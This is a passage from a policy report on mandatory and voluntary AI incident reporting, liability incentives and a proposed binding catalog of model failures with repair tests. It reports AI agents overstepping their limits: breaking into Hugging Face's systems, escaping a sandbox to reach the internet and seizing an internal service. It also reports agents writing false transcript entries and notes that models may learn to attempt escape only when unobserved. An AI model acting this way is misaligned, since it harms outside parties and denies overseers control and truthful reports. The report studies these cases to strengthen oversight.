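If the bill had covered OpenAI's models, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The agents gained unauthorised access to systems, which the bill makes reportable even without injuries, billions in damage or proof of catastrophic risk. The bill exempts behaviour in a test only if the test was designed to produce that behaviour, the model wasn't in public use, and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would do the same in real use. A break-in at an outside company would fail at least the first condition.

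But the clause on evading oversight sets no minimum severity. An agent's failed attempt to get around a restriction on its web access would seem to qualify. If companies are really looking into tens of thousands of incidents, the Commerce Department could receive more seven-day reports than it could read, unless the Secretary's guidelines narrowed the duty.

Developers would get strong legal protection in return for reporting. Courts couldn't admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use a report to reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty. Lawsuits and prosecutions over the incident could still proceed with evidence from other sources.

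This matters for a binding list, because an order to repair a model could well count as regulating its developer. An agency might argue that the public safety exception allows the order, but a company facing an expensive repair would probably challenge it in court. The order would be easier to defend if the agency confirmed the failure again from the victim's records or its own tests.

A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also make reporting mandatory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the July version, notes that the bill's deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and that its strongest powers apply only to risks on California's scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The post also warns that a drop in reported escapes could mean either that models have stopped trying to escape or that they have learned to try only when nobody is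 watching.

### Should near misses be reportable?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It argues that the public learned about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems AI agents broke into, and developers that chose to disclose them. If the law requires reports only after serious harm, regulators will mostly hear about failures that would have made the news anyway.

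Gomez and colleagues would require developers to report some events before any harm is confirmed, because a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or notice that its weights have been stolen, without ever finding out what happened next. The requirement would apply when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox.

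The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, thinks voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses, though it accepts that near misses can matter for safety. Officials who receive a report of every anomaly may overlook the serious ones. If the definition is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum also worries that a broad duty to report would make companies less open with one another, since they might share something they should have reported.

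Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any. Outsiders can't check this claim, which is a general drawback of voluntary channels.

A duty to report near misses might have alerted officials to problems at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. With a seven-day deadline, a report would have been due on July 12, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A report on the forbidden internet access that a team noticed in late May would have reached officials in early June, giving them more than a month to ask questions. But that assumes OpenAI would have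 recognised the access as a near miss. When a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, the staff on call advised that the test could continue. They might have looked harder under a legal duty, but they could still have misunderstood what they saw.

The Forum's concern about volume is serious if every near miss needs its own report within days. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could instead send a brief notice first and the details later, and could combine less urgent events into regular, anonymised reports. California already has a similar channel, through which large developers must send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the EU's Code, a near miss doesn't trigger a report, but a developer that reports a serious incident must eventually include any related patterns it has found, such as patterns in near-miss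 data.

Regular totals would show a regulator whether a type of failure was becoming more common, but the keeper of a binding list would need individual failures to confirm. So the law would also need to name a few events that developers must always report individually, even if nobody was hurt. An obvious candidate would be an agent breaking into an outside company's systems. This requirement would go further than the Forum wants, but it would meet the Forum's demand for precise definitions.

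### Who gets to read a report

Most reports go to one government office and stay there. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry or to let outsiders investigate. Another company with similar agents may therefore never hear about a failure it could have prevented in its own.

Even governments can have trouble sharing reports. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. These restrictions could keep a national security warning inside an Illinois state agency. The EU has an advantage because Article 78(5) of its AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under Moran's bill, congressional leaders would be told about reports, within 48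 hours if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, but the reports themselves would be exempt from public records laws.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and companies have trade secrets to protect. But a catalog needs only part of a report. CISA can publish an exploited software flaw's identification number, the affected product and the repair deadline without identifying a victim or explaining the attack. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws require the office that receives an AI incident report to publish anything comparable.

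## Why would a company report its own failures?

A law that requires developers to report their failures depends on their cooperation, because officials rarely learn of a failure that a company keeps to itself. The Philadelphia police had a false murder tip in their spam folder for more than eleven weeks, and they found out where it came from only because Anthropic told them. Before reporting a failure like that, a company's managers will want to know what consequences the company will face.

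### What a company loses and gains

Companies worry most about lawsuits. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A candid incident report explains what failed, when the engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Wei and Heim find that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, which asked about intentions rather than actual reporting, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports through discovery.

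Some firms respond by writing less down. This is worse than hiding a report from the government, because the company's own engineers lose the information too.

Reports also attract criticism and official attention. After Anthropic disclosed the false tip and the visa forms, the police complained about the delay and the White House demanded disclosures from every developer. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach within a day of discovering it, but California's attorney general is investigating anyway.

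Competitors can also use a company's report to fix the same flaw in their own products without the embarrassment of disclosing it, so each company does best if the others report and it doesn't. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists low cost as an advantage of a reporting system, since a company has to file something only when an event occurs. This keeps the cost of paperwork low, but paperwork is probably the smallest burden of reporting.

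The benefits are harder to quantify. The affected party may have evidence that the developer needs, as Hugging Face did. A company that reports a failure can also give its own account first, and nobody can later accuse it of a cover-up.

### When silence is cheaper

In an invented example, a developer discovers that its agent sometimes corrupts customers' files. If it reports this, lawsuits and lost business will cost $10 million, but early help and goodwill are worth $2 million, so reporting costs $8 million overall. If it fixes the problem quietly, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out. It would then lose the same $10 million, plus another $10 million because it hid the failure. On average, silence costs 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, half as much as reporting.

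Reporting is the cheaper choice only when:

chance of discovery × cost if discovered > cost of reporting

The table changes one thing at a time, with costs in millions of dollars.

| | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Silence |
| A $30 million fine for hiding a failure | 8 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Reporting |
| A 50% chance of discovery | 8 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Reporting |
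| A safe harbour that halves the $10 million for companies that report | 3 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Reporting |

The fine has to be large to make a difference. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation would raise the expected cost of silence from $4 million to only $4.2 million. The EU's maximum for the most capable models is 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $64 million. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company will take that into account.

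Real managers don't know these numbers, and some would report a failure because they think they should. But if reporting depends on conscience, the companies that most need oversight will report the least.

### Who takes part in reporting schemes

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central system for problems with medical products, come from device manufacturers that are legally required to report. The figure shows how much a regulator would miss without that requirement, but it isn't a compliance rate, because nobody has counted the reports manufacturers never filed.

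A voluntary reporting scheme can fail to attract companies, as one did on the US railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up C3RS, a confidential system for reporting close calls, and modelled it on aviation's successful ASRS. NASA runs both systems. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined C3RS, less than 3%, and some of them left because they considered it ineffective. Those 23 may carry more than 3% of the traffic, but most companies clearly saw no reason to take part.

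A trusted, neutral recipient isn't enough to get companies to report their failures. Wei and Heim credit the success of ASRS partly to its legal protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in its design. The FAA runs other voluntary programmes with labour unions, but unions hardly exist at AI companies. Wei and Heim doubt the model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data.

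A scheme for frontier AI would at least have far fewer companies to persuade than the railways did. But if one of them refused, the scheme would get no reports from a large part of the market.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compares what companies disclose about AI under this duty with what goes wrong.

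The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 types on MIT's list. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 (kappas of 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for filings). For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether the company had mentioned that type of risk.

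| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). If they had already disclosed that type of risk, they usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or edited it without adding anything about the risk.

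Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. Their results fit that explanation, but they could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost.

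Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies have a reason to disclose risks in general terms, which is much safer for them than reporting a specific failure. Research cited in the study found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

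The 50% figure is a lenient measure of disclosure, because one vague sentence about a type of risk could count. The 1.7% figure may make companies look more secretive than they are. Investors may not care about one misleading image in Google's search results, so the law may not require Alphabet to mention it. A company may also have reported an incident elsewhere, as carmakers do when they report crashes to NHTSA.

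Two other limits matter more for frontier AI. The study takes its incidents from databases that depend on media coverage, so it can't measure how often companies keep a failure completely secret. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic was private too, but it filed for a stock market listing in the autumn of 2026, so a later study could include it.

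### McGregor's advice to start with security

McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, says liability is why companies and governments mostly don't share incident data. A plaintiff has to show harm to win damages, and an incident record describes harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. A company lawyer who followed that trial could easily advise against keeping a detailed file of harms. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

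Governments that publish data on harmful products can make powerful companies easier to sue, so those companies resist. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to publish such data, and the fight continues. Sharing information about software flaws is politically easier because governments have coordinated it for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public.

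McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, clearly labeled as such, and include other failures once they have the staff and experience. Companies should collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability.

The advice to governments is politically realistic, but it postpones the most difficult cases. A company can present itself as a victim when someone attacks its model, but not when its coding agent deletes a customer's database during ordinary work. A register limited to attacks on AI systems would leave out every failure of the second kind. The Hugging Face breach would fit more easily because it was a break-in, but OpenAI's agents were the intruders, so OpenAI would fear liability as it would in any other case of harm.

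### What frontier developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's members share information with one another under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. The Forum's director lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum has also set up procedures to protect trade secrets and to comply with antitrust law, under which competitors who share information can be accused of collusion. It used the shared material to write guidance on handling prompts that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and it plans to try sharing with non-member developers. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges.

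In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found the details of how the agreement is implemented and used "unclear". It saw no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, systematically shares such information with other companies. It also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though California's reporting law had not yet taken effect.

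Developers seem most willing to share information when they are the victims. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting "distillation" attacks, in which outsiders use the answers from a company's model to train a rival one. These attacks harm all three companies, and none has to admit a fault to share ways of detecting them.

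The record is less encouraging for companies' own failures. The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Anthropic disclosed its own breaches only after that case became public. Members may have warned one another privately, but nobody outside the group could have acted on those warnings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer legal protections to encourage sharing, including through informal briefings to governments.

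### Protecting a company that reports

A company can already protect part of an investigation by having its lawyers run it. Legal privilege generally lets a company withhold its confidential communications with its lawyers from a court, but not the underlying facts. This could make engineers more candid, but it also gives the company a reason to keep the findings from everyone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this in cyber insurance, where firms suppress the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. McGregor's plan for lawyers and engineers to work together could have the same result, because the company could fix its own product without other companies learning anything from the failure.

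A safe harbour instead rewards a company for reporting its own failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional version in which a company can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases do not qualify. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early, candid reports.

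But a regulator can waive only its own penalties. A safe harbour that also covered customer lawsuits, which are the main fear, would need legislation, and it would harm victims if they lost the right to use the evidence. Too much protection could also make companies careless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies that obtain a safety certificate.

The case for protecting companies that report failures is strongest for near misses, because there is usually nobody to compensate. Abraham and colleagues suggest liability protections or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. In aviation, international rules already require no-blame investigations of them, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

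EU aviation law shows that reporting can be compulsory without being punitive. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes names from reports, and promotes a "just culture", in which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but can be for gross negligence or deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

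The comparison is imperfect because just culture mainly protects individuals, such as a pilot who misread an instrument, whereas the AI Act's duty falls on companies. A company can make an honest mistake too, but it can also decide to release a product early and accept the risk. Removing names would also offer less protection, because frontier developers are so few that the details of a failure could easily identify the company.

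### Employees and outsiders

Other people can report failures that a company won't, and they can change the company's calculation without reporting every one. In the example, the company is better off reporting a failure itself once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%, even without a fine or a safe harbour.

Employees usually learn of a failure first. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Someone who reports a smaller failure may have to rely on general employment law. Legal protection doesn't remove the fear of reprisals. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people worry about them even when a reporting system is anonymous, and in a small team colleagues can often guess who spoke up.

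Security researchers and other outsiders need somewhere to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of vendors had no channel for reports. About 48% of model providers had a programme for AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. Vendors often exclude harmful content from these programmes, although problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation make up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents. Researchers also risk legal trouble when they test a product without permission. Longpre and colleagues discuss safe harbours that protect researchers who act in good faith and report responsibly.

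Businesses that build products on another company's model could also report its failures. They may hear about a failure before the model's developer does, because consumers tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. These businesses also have less to lose than the developer by reporting a fault in the model, unless they fear losing access to it.

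### When a report leads to an expensive order

Getting companies to report becomes harder if a report can put a failure on a binding list. Suppose that, in the example, listing forces the developer to make a repair that costs $20 million more than its quiet fix. Reporting would now cost $28 million. Silence would cost $8 million (0.2 × $40 million), because the developer would have to make the repair only if someone found out. Even with the $30 million fine and the safe harbour from the table, reporting would cost $23 million and silence $14 million. The chance of discovery would have to rise from 20% to about 33% before reporting became cheaper.

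A stronger safe harbour can't solve this. The government can waive a fine and still get the failure repaired, but if it excuses the company from making the repair, the list has no purpose. The protections in Representative Moran's bill risk excusing repairs, because they could prevent an agency from using a company's report to order one.

One answer is to have companies report to an office with no enforcement power, as pilots report to NASA rather than the FAA. But if that office keeps every report to itself, the enforcer won't learn which model to list. If it passes reports on with the names attached, companies will treat it as part of the enforcer. It could instead describe the failure to the enforcer without naming the company, so that the enforcer knows what to look for and can gather its own evidence. With so few developers, though, the name might not stay secret for long.

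Separating the reporter from the enforcer works better in aviation partly because a pilot who reports a faulty instrument doesn't have to pay for a new one. CISA's catalog has a similar advantage, since a researcher or a vendor can report an attack and the order then binds the agencies that use the software. A frontier developer, by contrast, would often have to repair the failure it reported. An order that also bound rivals with the same flaw would reduce the developer's competitive disadvantage, but the developer would still have to pay the $20 million.

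A binding list for frontier AI would therefore need much of its evidence from people who wouldn't bear the cost of complying with it, such as victims, business customers, employees and outside testers. Developers' own reports would still help explain why a failure happened, and developers have less reason to withhold them once someone else has shown that it did.

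## Could an entry in a catalog oblige developers to act?

Even when victims, customers or outside testers have proved a failure beyond doubt, nobody has a duty to fix it unless a law, a contract or a regulator imposes one. CISA's directive does this for a list of exploited software flaws. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an equivalent list of AI model failures, but several proposals contain parts of one, and existing laws provide a few of the powers it would need.

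### The closest proposals

Some security experts want a catalog but don't address whether developers should have to act on its entries. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for a risk catalog and a system of identifiers for AI, because the CVE system doesn't cover it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* accepts that models fail in new ways, for example through poisoned training data, but argues that these failures don't fit the definition of a CVE vulnerability. NVIDIA releases its own models and would benefit from a rule that kept models off the CVE list, but it is right about the definition. A CVE vulnerability compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and an agent that sends the police a false murder tip doesn't obviously compromise any of them.

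GovAI proposes a duty to act that does not involve a catalog. It recommends that the law require developers to plan how to fix their failures, that someone check that they make the changes, and that other companies learn the lessons. The checking matters most, because a developer can easily write a plan and not follow it. But the proposal would not require a rival whose agents behave the same way to look for the failure in its own products, only to hear about it.

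*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that comes closer to making one company's failure oblige a whole industry to act. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The case might claim that the system can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If such a person did exploit a flaw with the system's help, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody was hurt.

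The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then examine the model and the developer's documents to find the root cause. Finally, it could require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their safety and security procedures. Ortega models these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

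This definition of an incident is clever because it lets people compare an event with what the developer has already written instead of arguing about harm. But it also rewards developers for claiming little, since fewer events would then weaken their claims. Before release, someone would have to reject safety cases that claim too little.

The regime also covers only extreme threats to national security, and only systems that the public can already use, though Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. An unreleased prototype did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach, so much of that incident would have fallen outside the regime. The duty to improve would begin when an agency made a decision after an investigation, whereas with a binding list it begins when the entry is added.

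### One model's defect or a type of failure

An entry could describe a defect in one model or a type of failure that many models might share. In the invented example of the clinic whose agent cancelled appointments, a narrow entry would describe a particular version of a model cancelling bookings without the approval its operator requires. A broad entry would describe agents taking irreversible actions without required approval, and would apply to every frontier developer.

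An entry that covers only one version of a model is easier to prove, but the developer could comply by retiring that version and selling a successor with the same tendency, and its competitors could ignore the entry. The FAA avoids this problem because aircraft of one type share a design, so a fault in one is evidence about the rest. Models from different companies don't share a design in that sense, but they can share what Longpre and colleagues call "universal flaws," which can affect many general-purpose systems. Anyone who finds such a flaw currently has to report it to each affected company separately.

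One company's failure is therefore a good reason to make other developers test their models, but not to make them all repair them. A catalog could handle this with linked entries. The defect entry would oblige the model's developer to fix the defect. The broader entry would oblige other developers to test their current models by a deadline and report the results. If another model failed the test, it would get its own defect entry. Developers whose models passed would pay for the test but not for retraining.

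The broader entry would have to be specific enough to test. For example, a tester could check "When the approval step is unavailable, the agent goes ahead without it" by disabling the approval step and seeing whether the agent continues. "Agents take harmful actions" is too broad for any developer to show that it had solved the problem.

The entry also has to identify who must act. *Position* (2024), a paper on AI security reporting, calls the ownership of a vulnerability an unresolved problem and argues that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI are "doomed to fail". That seems too pessimistic for many agent failures, because trials can help settle who should act. Suppose a coding tool built on another company's model deletes a database. If the model does the same in several other tools, its developer should fix the model. If the failure occurs in only one tool, the toolmaker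 probably gave the agent too much access. Either way, the toolmaker should contain the failure first, since it can cut off the agent's access immediately.

### What to publish

CISA lists flaws that attackers already use and that have a fix, so attackers learn fairly little from a listing. An entry for a jailbreak could do more damage, because the jailbreak may still work when the entry appears. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that anyone who keeps a database of ways to attack or misuse frontier models strongly consider limiting public access to it.

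The catalog's keeper could send the technique to developers in confidence and publish only an identifier, the affected models and the deadline. Attackers would still learn which models are vulnerable. Business customers would be unable to check whether their own products are vulnerable, so the keeper should publish more once the developers have fixed the flaw.

Secrecy makes much less sense when there is no attacker. Few people would gain anything by learning how an agent can accidentally skip an approval step, but every clinic that uses the agent needs to know. By default, a catalog should therefore publish control incidents and keep unrepaired jailbreaks confidential.

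### Repairs without a patch

For most software flaws, CISA can tell agencies to install the vendor's update. Flaws in AI models seldom have an equivalent fix, but developers can take many other measures. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The table applies six kinds of measure to the clinic.

| Measure | What would change at the clinic | Main weakness |
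|---|---|---|
| Fewer tool permissions | The booking system refuses a cancellation without a staff member's code | Protects only the products that adopt it |
| Filter | A second program blocks cancellations that look unapproved | Misses some and blocks some proper ones |
| Restricted access | Only clinics where a person checks every action may use the agent | Depends on how carefully people check |
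| Rollback | The developer goes back to the previous version | The old version may have other flaws |
| Retraining | The developer trains the model to wait for approval | Takes time and may change other behaviour |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Customers who had no problem lose it too |

Removing a permission is usually the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. It can still fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Retraining is the only measure in the table that changes the tendency itself while keeping the new model, and it could protect every product built on that model. But nobody can yet confirm from a model's weights that the tendency has gone.

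These differences suggest two deadlines for each entry, a short one for containing the failure and a longer one for repairing it. CISA similarly lets an agency isolate a product that the agency can't update in time. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI locked away its prototype and Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These measures were quick, but they didn't change how a model behaves.

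CISA's rule that a listed flaw must have a clear fix would also need to change. A developer can always switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, so a fix would always exist and the rule would exclude nothing. The catalog's keeper should instead ask whether any available measure is proportionate to the harm. Withdrawing a widely used model because it sent one false tip to the police, for example, would be disproportionate.

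The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and websites can remove the old files, but neither step changes the copies that other people already run. An order to users would therefore achieve more than an order to the developer. If CISA told agencies to replace a faulty model, each agency would have to deal with its own copies, even if the developer was abroad or had gone out of business.

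Criminals would ignore such an order, so the decision to release the weights matters more than any later catalog entry. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of three major federal bills on frontier AI, counts releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

### How to prove a repair

An agency's tools can check whether a machine has a software update. For a model, the best available proof is usually a test, and passing it is a matter of probability. Suppose that the clinic's agent skipped the approval step in one of every 100 runs, and that the entry requires a rate below one in 10,000. The tester could require 30,000 runs without a failure. An agent that fails exactly once in 10,000 runs would pass this test only about 5% of the time:

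0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

The test can also fail good repairs. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs is ten times better than the entry requires, but it would have about a 26% chance of failing the test through bad luck. Its developer would reasonably want another try, but unlimited tries would let poor repairs pass. An agent exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The keeper would therefore have to count every attempt or use a longer test that allows a few failures.

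A developer could also fix only what it expects the test to cover. If the test uses a clinic's booking system, training on booking systems might solve the problem there and leave the agent just as likely to mishandle a pharmacy's orders. Jailbreak fixes can be similarly limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers consistently find others. So the tester needs variants that the developer hasn't seen, with different industries, tools and wording, and has to replace them as developers learn what they contain.

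A repair can also make the agent useless to the clinic, because an agent that never cancels anything would pass the approval test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends verifying that fixes don't introduce new problems. The clinic's test should therefore include cancellations that staff have approved, to check that the agent still carries them out. The tester should count these in the booking system's records rather than the agent's transcript, because some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their transcripts.

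An independent party should run the test, or at least supervise it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", which the largest developers would have to hire. To get a licence, an organisation would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking whether the developer had taken it. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

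This gives verifiers a strong reason to find weaknesses and put repairs in writing. It could also lead them to protect themselves by recommending every conceivable measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. This is persuasive for repair tests, since the government would be testing a few companies' models for known failures.

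Once a model passes, the developer's duty can end, but the entry should stay on the list. Later training could bring the failure back, so the developer should repeat the test on each new version. A confirmed recurrence in real use should reopen the entry even if the model passed every test, much as NHTSA opened a new inquiry after Tesla's Autopilot recall.

### Using the government's own purchases

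Purchasing is the legal route that needs the least new law. CISA can already order civilian agencies to deal with risks to federal information and systems, so it could plausibly tell them to stop using a listed version of a model until the developer proved it had fixed the failure. The legal basis for the order would be strong if the agent had deleted a federal agency's files, but weak if it had only misled a city's police.

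A developer often serves the same model to all its customers, so a fix made for the government could benefit everyone. But the developer could instead give federal agencies a version with fewer permissions and change nothing for anyone else. A developer that doesn't need federal customers could also do without them.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI policy includes its own purchasing condition, based on assessments of new models. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this condition would bind developers only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could keep up with every frontier release. Checking models against a list of confirmed failures would be less work for CAISI, because testing for a known failure is easier than searching for unknown ones. CAISI would still need staff who could run tens of thousands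 of trials.

### Orders from a regulator

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the provider of a general-purpose model implement mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Such commitments could suit a repair that takes months of engineering.

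The Commission can request mitigation measures, though, only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. Most failures in a catalog would fall well short of that. A catalog entry is also not grounds for action under the Act, so the Commission would have to build each case separately.

Congress hasn't enacted a comparable power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None of the three is known to include a binding list, so the last row of the table is an inference about where one could fit.

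| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who assesses models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Developers' own frameworks | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Where an entry could fit | Minimum requirements for frameworks | Condition of approval | Safety standard |

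According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

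The conditions for lifting an order could work very well as a test of repair. But the power is meant for emergencies, with risks on the scale of those in California's law, whereas CISA can set a deadline for fixing a flaw that has never hurt anyone. The order also expires after 90 days unless the government makes a second finding. This puts pressure on the government rather than the developer, which can do nothing and hope the order lapses. An entry on a binding list would stay open until the developer had proved its repair.

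The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A regulator that approves releases could require each new model to pass the repair tests for all relevant entries. This would stop a developer from avoiding an entry's tests by retiring the faulty version, but it would do less about models that people already use.

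The draft SAFE AI Act is the best fit for a catalog, because its safety standards would apply to every covered developer and the government could turn a type of failure into a standard. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage.

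Other proposals also focus on emergencies. A bipartisan bill from Representative Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

A listing could also have legal consequences without any order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. If a company ignored a public entry about its own model and the same failure then hurt someone, the company would have trouble arguing that it had been careful. The SAFE AI Act would add to the pressure to act on entries by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and this liability would give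 companies another reason to fight each listing.

### The right to appeal

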